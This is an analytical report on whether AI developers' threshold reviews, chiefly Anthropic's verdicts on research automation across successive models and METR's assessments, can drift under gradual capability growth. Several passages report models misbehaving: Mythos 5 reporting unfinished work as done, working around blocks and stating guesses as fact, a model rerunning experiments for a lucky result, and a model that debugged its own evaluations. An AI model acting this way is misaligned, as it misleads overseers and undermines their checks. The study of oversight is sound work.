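In the second study, participants stopped approving after round 12 and made their own guesses of what the jars contained, and they were paid for accuracy. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the other group $10.23. If these figures are right, the slow rise raised people's own guesses by about a dollar, but many of them had still approved amounts well above what they believed.

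In the first study, approval in the gradual group rose from 26 per cent in round 11 to 61 per cent in round 12, although the two estimates differed by only a cent. The second study had nearly the same jump. Gino and Bazerman suggested that approvers might have rewarded small breaches or become less sensitive to repeated ones. Neither explanation accounts for why approval jumped at that point, when the estimates had been rising steadily since round 2.

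Bazerman has written that he "lost faith in the paper's claims". On Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with Gino describe where their data came from, he reports that she was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that the replication did not confirm the original results. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) had presented what they called evidence of fraud in four other papers that Gino co-wrote. In 2025 she became the first faculty member in Harvard's history to lose tenure, according to GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025). Gino has denied falsifying data.

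The 2009 paper therefore provides almost no evidence that reviewers tolerate slow change more than sudden change. The idea remains plausible, since a single failed replication doesn't prove that they react to both in the same way. But one of the paper's two authors has disowned its percentages, so they are poor support for an argument about AI safety reviews.

Other researchers have studied how people's own misconduct grows. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) attributes part of this growth to moral disengagement, in which people excuse themselves from their own standards. Big Think quotes researchers who gave people three rounds of problems with a chance to cheat for money. When the reward rose gradually, 60 per cent cheated in the last round, for $2.50 a problem. Only about 30 per cent did so among people who had been unable to cheat in the first two rounds. The gradual increase may not explain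 this difference, because the first group may simply have learned that cheating went unpunished. The experiment also tested people's own conduct, while a reviewer judges someone else's work, and a developer that reviews its own models falls between the two.

### Categories that grow and shrink

People's standards can shift even when nothing changes gradually. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues ran seven studies in which people judged items one after another. Partway through, the researchers changed how common a category was. People began to call purple dots blue when blue dots became rare, and to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare.

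The third category was ethical. According to Scientific American, the researchers wrote hundreds of mock research proposals, and independent raters confirmed that they ranged from ethical through ambiguous to unethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants began to reject ambiguous ones.

Levari and colleagues still found the effect when the change in prevalence was abrupt, when they told participants that the change was coming, and even when they instructed and paid them to ignore it. A developer that warns its reviewers about drifting standards may therefore not prevent the drift. These results also make it doubtful that people can hold a standard fixed just by trying.

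This result suggests that reviewers would begin to object to milder models if dangerous ones became rare, which would be reassuring for AI safety. In a series of releases that steadily speeds up AI research, however, impressive models become more common. Scientific American also mentions a case in which people's concept of "blue" contracted, apparently because blue dots had become more common. If "substantially accelerating" behaves in the same way, each impressive model raises the standard for the next, and a speed-up that would have alarmed reviewers at release 0 may look ordinary by release 8. Reviewers would then say "met" late, as with hysteresis, but because their standard had risen rather than because they were keeping an earlier verdict.

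Rarity can also narrow a category. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the 2018 result with a large body of work, mostly on visual search, in which people miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare. In those experiments, people become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. A reviewer who has only ever judged a research automation threshold "not met" could be in a similar situation, since she is looking for something she has never found. She would be too slow to say "met" if she behaved like people in the visual search experiments, and too quick if she behaved like those in Levari's.

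### Whether earlier cases stay in view

The difference between perceptual and evaluative tasks does not by itself explain these disagreements. Levari and colleagues found the same kind of shift in judgments of dots and of research proposals, while the two colour experiments, both perceptual, gave opposite results. Incentives do not explain the disagreements either, because Levari's participants shifted their standards even when they could earn money by keeping them constant.

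A better candidate is what people compare each case with. The psychologist Christopher Hsee found in 1998 that people who judge options separately sometimes prefer the one that offers less. A small cup overflowing with ice cream can seem more generous than a larger serving in a cup that it doesn't fill. People who see both can compare the amounts directly. A replication with 403 participants, described in SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), supported this preference in separate judgments. The effect was larger than the original in one study (0.99 standard deviations against 0.70) and less than half the original size in another (0.32 against 0.74). The replication gave weaker support to the finding that would help a reviewer, that people choose the larger option when they see both.

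Harvard Magazine's *Making Organizations Moral* describes a test of a similar idea in hiring by Bazerman, van Geen and Bohnet. Supervisors who assessed job candidates one at a time tended to favour men for quantitative tasks and women for verbal ones. When supervisors saw male and female candidates side by side, they relied on performance data and the gender bias disappeared.

These experiments did not involve a slowly changing series, so they support side-by-side review of AI models only indirectly. Such a review would also help only if it included an early release, not just the previous one. A developer could give one panel the reports in order and another panel the same reports shuffled, with the model names removed. A consistent difference between the panels' verdicts would show that order was affecting the determination, which a developer cannot learn from a single run of reviews.

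### From laboratory subjects to safety reviewers

None of these subjects reviewed AI models, but their task had the same form, with one person judging cases in order and giving the same kind of verdict each time. Order effects are therefore a reasonable worry in model reviews, though we can't predict their size or even their direction from these experiments.

Gino and Bazerman's participants reportedly took about six seconds over each decision, while months may pass between model releases. That delay should weaken any effect that depends on having just seen the previous case. It could also strengthen the influence of the previous verdict, because a reviewer who no longer remembers the last model well may start from the last report, which contains a verdict of "not met" and the reasons for it.

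Staff changes could make a group more or less likely to notice gradual growth in what models can do. A newcomer hasn't spent two years getting used to better models, so she may notice growth that a colleague now takes for granted. But she also has less first-hand knowledge of the early models and may defer to the colleague. The experiments tested individual judges, so they don't show which effect would be stronger in a group that discusses its verdict.

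Reviewers also have to recognise the far end of the series from a description, because none of them has yet worked with an AI system that fully automates AI research. The subjects in the colour experiments had all seen clear greens before they took part.

Written criteria are the main protection a safety framework adds. They prevent reviewers from quietly changing the wording of the threshold, but reviewers can still change what they count as "substantially" or "dramatically". Levari's participants shifted their use of ordinary words even when they were trying not to. A numerical threshold leaves less room for this shift, but only if reviewers can measure the quantity. Gino and Bazerman's approvers had a precise limit of 10 per cent but had to judge the contents of each jar by eye.

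## What developers decided, model by model

Anthropic has published enough per-model judgments to show how its reasoning changed from one model to the next. It published a *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, followed by cards for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Claude Mythos Preview in April, and Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. (Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards.) In all four cards, and in the later card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the research automation threshold then in force.

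| Model | Date | Threshold in force | Main evidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Fully automating an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Task tests, survey of 18 staff, impressions of long tasks | Ruling it out is "becoming increasingly difficult" |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | The same | Survey of 16 staff | "more tenuous than for any previous model" |
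| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Replacing the whole research staff, or doubling the pace of progress | Daily use at Anthropic, trend in capabilities | "less confidence than for any prior model" |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | As for Mythos Preview | Daily use, trend, unpublished internal measures | "well below" Anthropic's human engineers |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | As for Mythos Preview | Comparison with Mythos 5, distance from replacing staff | "not close" to replacing staff |

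The verdict was the same in all five cards, but Anthropic replaced the threshold once and came to rely less on scored tests and more on the judgment of people who use the models.

### Tests that the models outgrew

Anthropic had relied mainly on rule-out tests, tasks so basic to a junior researcher's job that a model that fails one cannot do the job. Passing proves much less, because the tests covered only short pieces of the job, which also involves weeks of work with little supervision.

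Opus 4.5 scored too high for these tests to rule out the threshold. On one set, which included scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects, it scored 0.604, and ruling it out required a score below 0.6. Anthropic pointed out that the model had only just reached the cutoffs, but a small margin over a cutoff is little evidence of how far the model is from the threshold itself.

Anthropic therefore also surveyed 18 of its technical staff, most of them recruited from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, its coding tool. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work. Anthropic had decided in advance to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought it could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below 3×. None thought the model had crossed the threshold,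 though two described it, with caveats, as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher. The median estimate of the boost was 2×.

This cutoff was loose. The survey would have counted towards "not met" even if eight of the 18 had said the model could replace a junior researcher. These were the people who knew the model best, so if eight of them had thought so, there would have been a substantial chance that they were right. Far fewer than eight did, so the loose cutoff did no harm this time.

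Someone outside Anthropic who had read only this card had good reason to be unsure of the verdict. The verdict is much more believable assuming Opus 4.5 was not much more capable than earlier models that were clearly below the threshold. Anthropic did not make this argument, but an outsider probably needed something like it to agree with the company.

The assumption resembles the tolerance premise but is weaker, because it makes "not met" likely rather than certain. It is sensible for a single release but becomes less reliable over many. If each step of this size has a 5 per cent chance of crossing the line, someone who assumes continuity will be right about one release 95 per cent of the time, but right about fourteen in a row less than half the time (0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49). Fresh evidence along the way would restore some confidence, depending on how good it is.

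### Opus 4.6 and the survey of sixteen

Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 on the research tasks, again just above the mark. It also passed most of a second set of tests, which Anthropic then decided to discontinue.

In one test, the model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy computation. Anthropic estimates that a 4× speed-up takes a human expert about one hour, a 200× speed-up about eight hours and a 300× speed-up about forty. With Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), Opus 4.6 reached 190×, less than the 252× of its predecessor, Opus 4.5. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427×. Anthropic took this gap as a sign that current tools were holding back some of the model's abilities.

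Anthropic said its verdict rested primarily on a survey of 16 members of technical staff. It asked them whether there was a more than 50 per cent chance that, with better scaffolding and tools, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. This time Anthropic did not concentrate on the heaviest users, because their work might be unusually easy to automate. It set no cutoff, but expected a model at the threshold to get many yes answers across most or all kinds of work.

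Eleven of the 16 participants said that replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely with the improvements, and two said it was already possible. Taken literally, the last five answers met the threshold. Several of the five had contradicted themselves elsewhere, for example by doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It summarized the result as 0 of 16 believing the model could become such a replacement.

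Anthropic had good reason to follow up on the contradictions, but following up only with the people who said yes can only lower the count of yes answers. It mentions no follow-up with the eleven who said no. Some of them may have been thinking of a harder threshold, or might have become more optimistic after the same conversation.

The uncorrected answers would still have passed the cutoff for Opus 4.5, since five of 16 is less than half and the median productivity gain was again 100 per cent. So it seems unlikely that Anthropic dropped the cutoff, or followed up as it did, to avoid a different verdict. But without a cutoff, nobody outside the company could tell how many yes answers would have led to "met".

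The change of participants also makes the two surveys hard to compare. The mean productivity gain fell from 220 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 152 per cent for Opus 4.6, although the newer model was almost certainly no less useful. Anthropic noted that earlier surveys had focused on "superusers". The sample of 16 was also small. Even if all of them had said no from the start, up to about 17 per cent of comparable staff might have disagreed with them, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

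Anthropic was open about how weak its case was. It described Opus 4.6 as in a "gray zone", with an unclear margin to the threshold, and thought it highly likely that models in the near future could cross it. It also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations. A misaligned model could have used this access to influence its results, though Anthropic considered this unlikely.

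The verdict mattered less in practice than its wording suggests. The threshold required a level of security that Anthropic already had, and a report arguing that the company had reduced the risk from models pursuing misaligned goals to an acceptable level. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write such reports for all later frontier models that were clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to make difficult calls about edge cases. It wrote one for Opus 4.6 even though it judged that the model had not met the threshold. Applying a safeguard before a model clearly meets the threshold is a good way to deal with a blurry border when the safeguard is easy to implement. It would be much harder with a safeguard like OpenAI's halt on development, which few companies would accept several releases early.

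### METR's review

In its February 2026 risk report, which covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from these models automating research in any domain was very low. METR examined Anthropic's argument and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Most of METR's criticism concerned the survey of model use. It thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Its own earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A survey about replacing researchers would miss such a speed-up, even with a larger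 sample.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report, but by then it had its own evaluations of the model, and there were no public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in a key domain. METR's agreement supports Anthropic's verdict but not the process behind it, because some of the evidence that convinced METR did not exist when Anthropic released the model. A process that relies on weak evidence may reach correct verdicts only because the models are still far enough from the threshold.

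### A trend that bent upwards

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied its new threshold and also measured progress across its whole series of models. It combined many benchmark scores into one number per model, using its own version of an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. It plotted these numbers against time and fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The ratio of the slopes is in effect a measure of how much progress sped up.

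The ratio of the new pace of progress to the old was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which model Anthropic chose as the breakpoint. Whether the pace had at least doubled therefore depended on a choice between reasonable breakpoints. Anthropic accepted that progress had accelerated but gave four reasons why this did not meet the threshold.

The most direct evidence was that human researchers had made the advances behind the jump. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate publicly, though it gave external reviewers more detail.

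Anthropic also argued from productivity. On average, its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company argued that this does not make progress four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It said that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. If the pace grows as a power of productivity (a simplification), a 40-fold gain that doubles the pace implies an exponent of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain then makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. The conclusion depends heavily on that exponent, since at 0.5 the same fourfold gain would double the pace.

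The third reason was experience from the first weeks of internal use, when staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real, but smaller or of a different kind than it had seemed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic admitted that it had checked only the positive claims, so this follow-up was one-sided in the same way as the one in the Opus 4.6 survey.

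The remaining reason matters most for the sorites problem. Anthropic noted that the upward bend reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so if AI had caused it, the responsible models would be earlier ones. Nobody had yet observed what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors. The same would be true of every later release, because reviewers only see what a model did for AI research when the next model arrives, and by then they are judging the next one. If they rule "not met" each time because earlier models caused the measured acceleration, and never reopen the old verdicts, they could keep doing so however fast progress becomes. However, Anthropic promised to keep watching the trend, and its pace route does not depend on which model was responsible.

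Anthropic said that the largest factor in its verdict was its staff's daily use of the model. The Responsible Scaling Officer made the qualitative judgment that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic conceded that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment, and published examples of the model's failures instead. In one, after finishing an optimisation task, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, trying to get a lucky measurement. However, Mythos Preview also rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning project, where Opus 4.6 had found two. External testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to do the same.

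### When one verdict rests on another

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it didn't hold one this time. It was partly relying on the Opus 4.6 follow-up to interpret the new answers, which is the clearest case in these cards of reasoning from one model to a stronger one. This probably didn't decide the verdict, because the survey had only a supporting role.

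The verdicts on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which came out between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, depended much more directly on an earlier verdict, the one on Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was more capable than both, so Anthropic could rely on a limit inherited from it. Anthropic later explained that it could not do this for Mythos 5, because that model advanced the company's capability frontier.

Such an inheritance resembles the small-steps argument but runs in the opposite direction. If Mythos Preview could not replace Anthropic's researchers, a less capable model can't either, however many weaker models one compares with it. The tolerance premise instead extends a judgment from a weaker model to a slightly stronger one, which is how errors accumulate. OpenAI's rule for derived models allows inheritance in this riskier direction, because fine-tuning can make a model better at a task.

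Inheriting a verdict from a stronger model has two limits. The inherited verdict is only as reliable as the original, in which Anthropic had less confidence than in any earlier verdict. Inheritance also works less well for the pace route than for the replacement route, because the pace of progress depends on how widely staff use the models and how well the models fit into the work. The pace could therefore double while a company releases only cheaper or weaker models.

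Anthropic reasoned slightly differently about Opus 5, describing its AI research capabilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5. "Comparable" isn't transitive, as the ten-per-cent series showed, so the last model in a long chain could be far more capable than the first even if each was comparable to the one before. But Anthropic also based its verdict on Opus 5 not being close to replacing Anthropic's staff and not having caused the required acceleration.

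In at least one place, Anthropic recognized the problem and rejected the sorites reasoning, though the case concerned biological weapons rather than AI research. The system card for Opus 4.6 includes a test of creative biology that has no obvious passing score, so it mainly shows whether a model is much better than earlier ones. Anthropic declined to treat the result as strong evidence that the model was below the biological threshold, because of a "frog-boiling effect" in which gradual changes hide the crossing of important thresholds.

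### Mythos 5 and the moving trend line

Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 directly by collecting failures from a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it was not, and in nine it worked around a block instead of stopping. Once, while monitoring a new release, the model undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. These are serious faults in a colleague, and they show that the model was unreliable. However, Anthropic gave no comparable figures for its human staff, so the sample doesn't show how far the model was from the threshold.

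Anthropic used the index again to judge the pace of progress. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and Mythos Preview 158.9, both above the old trend line by about the same amount. Anthropic concluded that the line had moved up once, with Mythos Preview, and that progress had then continued at its earlier rate. If AI had begun to speed up its own development, the company would have expected Mythos 5 to be further above the old line than Mythos Preview was.

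The argument is reasonable, since a single jump is not a lasting change of pace, but the evidence for it is weak. The 95 per cent ranges of the two scores, 157.3 to 165.4 and 156.2 to 162.8, overlap so much that one can hardly tell from the data whether progress returned to its old pace or accelerated further.

The method could also mislead reviewers who used it repeatedly. Suppose each release used to add two points to the index and now adds four, the usual two plus a jump of two. Progress is twice as fast, but a reviewer who shifts the old line up to the latest model every time will always see the usual growth plus a one-off jump. Anthropic's policy guards against this because it calls for comparing the new pace with periods without significant AI contributions, provided that reviewers go back to those periods. In this case, Anthropic shifted the line only once, and there was no second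 jump to explain away.

Anthropic also consulted internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its work, which it mostly keeps unpublished for competitive reasons. It interpreted them as showing that AI helped substantially with specific, well-scoped tasks but fell well short of doubling the overall pace. Before release, METR tested a version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and, according to Anthropic, could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities with them. METR considered the results consistent with a model roughly on trend, and thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

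### A rising quantity and a changing standard

The capabilities themselves certainly rose. In June 2026 Anthropic found that one of its tests, in which a model speeds up the training of a small language model, had given results that depended on which processor each run happened to use. It fixed the processor and tested the recent models again:

| Model | Speed-up in the repeated test |
|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 3.95× |
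| Opus 4.5 | 16.45× |
| Opus 4.6 | 30.75× |
| Mythos Preview | 60.81× |
| Mythos 5 | 69.61× |

Repeating the test raised Mythos Preview's score 43 per cent above its published value. The repeat also serves as a side-by-side comparison that includes an early release, which separate cards cannot provide. But the test measures only one narrow skill, and a score can fall for reasons that have little to do with ability. For example, Opus 4.8 scored 32.64×, compared with 50.67× for Opus 4.7, because it usually rated its result good enough after one round of follow-up improvements and stopped.

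In one clear case, again in biology, Anthropic changed the mark itself. In an exercise where experts use a model to plan how to reconstruct a virus, it had treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors, out of a possible 18, as an important sign of growing capability. In the Opus 4.6 card it lowered the mark to 1.8, after further analysis and advice from experts. Groups using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the change did not affect that model's result. Two months later, groups using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have counted as a warning under the old mark but did not under the new one. The new mark may well be better, since a single critical error can ruin a protocol. Because both marks are numbers, anyone can see the change and work out its effect.

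Nobody can do the same for the AI research verdicts. When models passed the rule-out tests, Anthropic could reasonably conclude that the tests were no longer informative, because passing them was never meant to prove that a model met the threshold. But Anthropic had no test that could show a model did meet it. As each form of evidence stopped pointing clearly to "not met", Anthropic moved to a less formal one, and it never specified a result that would have led to a verdict of "met".

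The threshold also changed. Anthropic's new policy has a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems in sensitive positions. Anthropic describes it as similar in spirit to the old one about entry-level researchers and believes that several past models would meet it. So Anthropic still treated the risk behind the old threshold as present, but now judged automated research against a much more demanding one. The fall in confidence up to April and the firmer language of June therefore don't measure how close the models were to a single fixed threshold.

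A sliding standard would produce this sequence of verdicts, and so would honest measurement of capabilities that were rising but still below the threshold. The documents seem to contain evidence of both, and readers can't separate them, mainly because the later verdicts depend on a vague phrase. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing its researchers and engineers, and used nearly the same words for Mythos 5 and Opus 5. All three statements may be true, since "not close" can stay true through several releases that each bring the models closer. Anthropic could check whether the models had moved closer by asking the same staff to rate Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in one sitting, on fixed questions and with a cutoff chosen beforehand.

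## What the whole series showed when it was measured together

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic and METR each estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving as a series. Their central estimates were close to the doubling that Anthropic's policy sets as a threshold, although Anthropic had not found that any single model met it.

### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August, covered February to July and rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, and that its models had saturated its best task-based tests. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

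Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators, which are meant to show a change of pace before benchmark scores do, pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Zinner also quotes Anthropic on the causes. The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, which it showed to METR. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered this more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

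"Less than a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but nobody can measure AI progress to within 1.5 per cent, so the difference means very little. A reader of only the public version could easily have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In Anthropic's defence, it thought the true figure was probably lower than its estimate, and METR could criticise the difference between the two versions only because Anthropic had shared both.

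METR published its criticism on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not. Someone who puts the chance of a crossing at 35 per cent could consistently make both statements.

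In the same month as those models, Anthropic had judged that Opus 5 was "not close" to replacing its staff. That may well have been true even if the pace of progress was very close to the threshold, because progress can double in pace without any model replacing anyone. METR had criticised Anthropic's February argument for overlooking this possibility.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's other document of 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the most thorough outside study of the whole series. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmark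 scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

The main measurement used the capability index from Anthropic's system cards. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In a passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR wrote that Anthropic had made about as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

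METR's overall judgment also drew on interviews and on data that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. Some members disagreed with the conclusion.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
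|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's main index estimate, since October 2025 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, October | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

The 95 per cent interval understates the total uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

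A made-up example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose a developer's models solve 50 per cent of a set of tasks, then 75 per cent a year later, and 87.5 per cent a year after that. If the tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard, the second year brought half as much progress as the first, because it added 12.5 percentage points instead of 25. But if very hard tasks are much rarer than moderately hard ones, a model may have to improve a great deal to solve the last few. On a scale where each halving of the failures counts as an equal step, the two years brought equal progress. On a logistic scale, which statisticians often use for test scores, the second year brought about 77 per cent as much as the first.

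This uncertainty differs from the ordinary measurement error in the ten-per-cent series. More test results would make the scores more precise but might not show which scale is right for "aggregate capabilities". The problem also gets worse as models approach full marks. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, similarly described public models as getting harder to measure.

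The lower figure of 1.4 comes from analyzing models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case the company's old pace was faster than it looked and the acceleration is smaller. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also said that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, so some of the later speed-up could be a return to a more normal pace.

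Taken together, the estimates make it very likely that progress accelerated, but they neither prove nor rule out that its pace at least doubled.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Anthropic's threshold depends on both how much faster progress is and why. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. Lorica (2026) also calls this figure tentative in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share.

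The 80 per cent makes a surprising difference to whether the threshold was met. Suppose that progress is exactly twice as fast as before and that AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the extra pace. Without AI, progress would then be 1.2 times as fast as before. The policy requires the new pace to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, but it is only 2/1.2, or about 1.67 times that pace. For AI to double the pace on this calculation, overall progress would have to be about 2.67 times as fast as before. (This takes METR's guess as a share of the added speed. If the causes multiply, the required factor is about 2.4.)

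The policy's other baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly, whereas METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. If that faster pace lasted for three generations before AI contributed significantly, it would become the baseline, and a doubling would be even harder to reach.

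On this strict reading, METR's central figures put Anthropic near the threshold but not past it. However, the policy requires only that the doubling be plausibly "substantially attributable" to automation, a condition that would add little if AI alone already had to double the pace. The text therefore also fits a looser reading, on which overall progress has to double and AI has to account for most of the increase. An 80 per cent share of the doubling would surely be substantial. Ajeya Cotra of METR seems to have read the policy in a similar way. The AI newsletter thezvi quotes her as writing that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed".

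The remaining condition is that the trend, if it continues, seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. METR found no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It concluded that there was a "significant risk" of faster acceleration, which is a weaker claim than "likely". It was not confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

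Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains in their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This was twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If, as Anthropic suggested in April, doubling the pace of progress takes roughly a 40-fold gain in productivity, a 12-fold gain would make progress about 1.6 times as fast. That is close to the 1.67 above, but both calculations are too rough for the agreement to mean much.

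The interviews help explain how AI could speed up research without replacing researchers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR heard that AI mostly assisted people and did not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

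### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. METR acknowledged that the public must therefore rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

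Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason has some force, since faster progress elsewhere would increase the risk that the threshold is meant to manage. But the same reason would apply to almost any good evidence of acceleration, so a developer might be willing to publish less as it gets closer to the threshold.

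Bot Mutiny describes other limits on METR's independence. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, at a point when METR had not yet reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. This gives METR a reason to soften its criticism, although it did publish its conclusion that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration.

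Full publication might not settle whether the threshold had been crossed, since people who had seen nearly all the evidence still disagreed. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it.

### One jump or lasting acceleration

A critic could object that Anthropic's progress did not accelerate gradually but jumped once, when the company built Mythos Preview. The sorites would then be a poor description of what happened, because the paradox needs small steps. Reviewers of a single model should notice a large step, and Anthropic's reviewers did notice this one.

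Anthropic's own index gave the objection some support. The company fitted a line to the scores of its frontier models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, equal to about five months of progress at the old pace. Opus 4.7, a weaker model that came out later, scored only about one point above the line.

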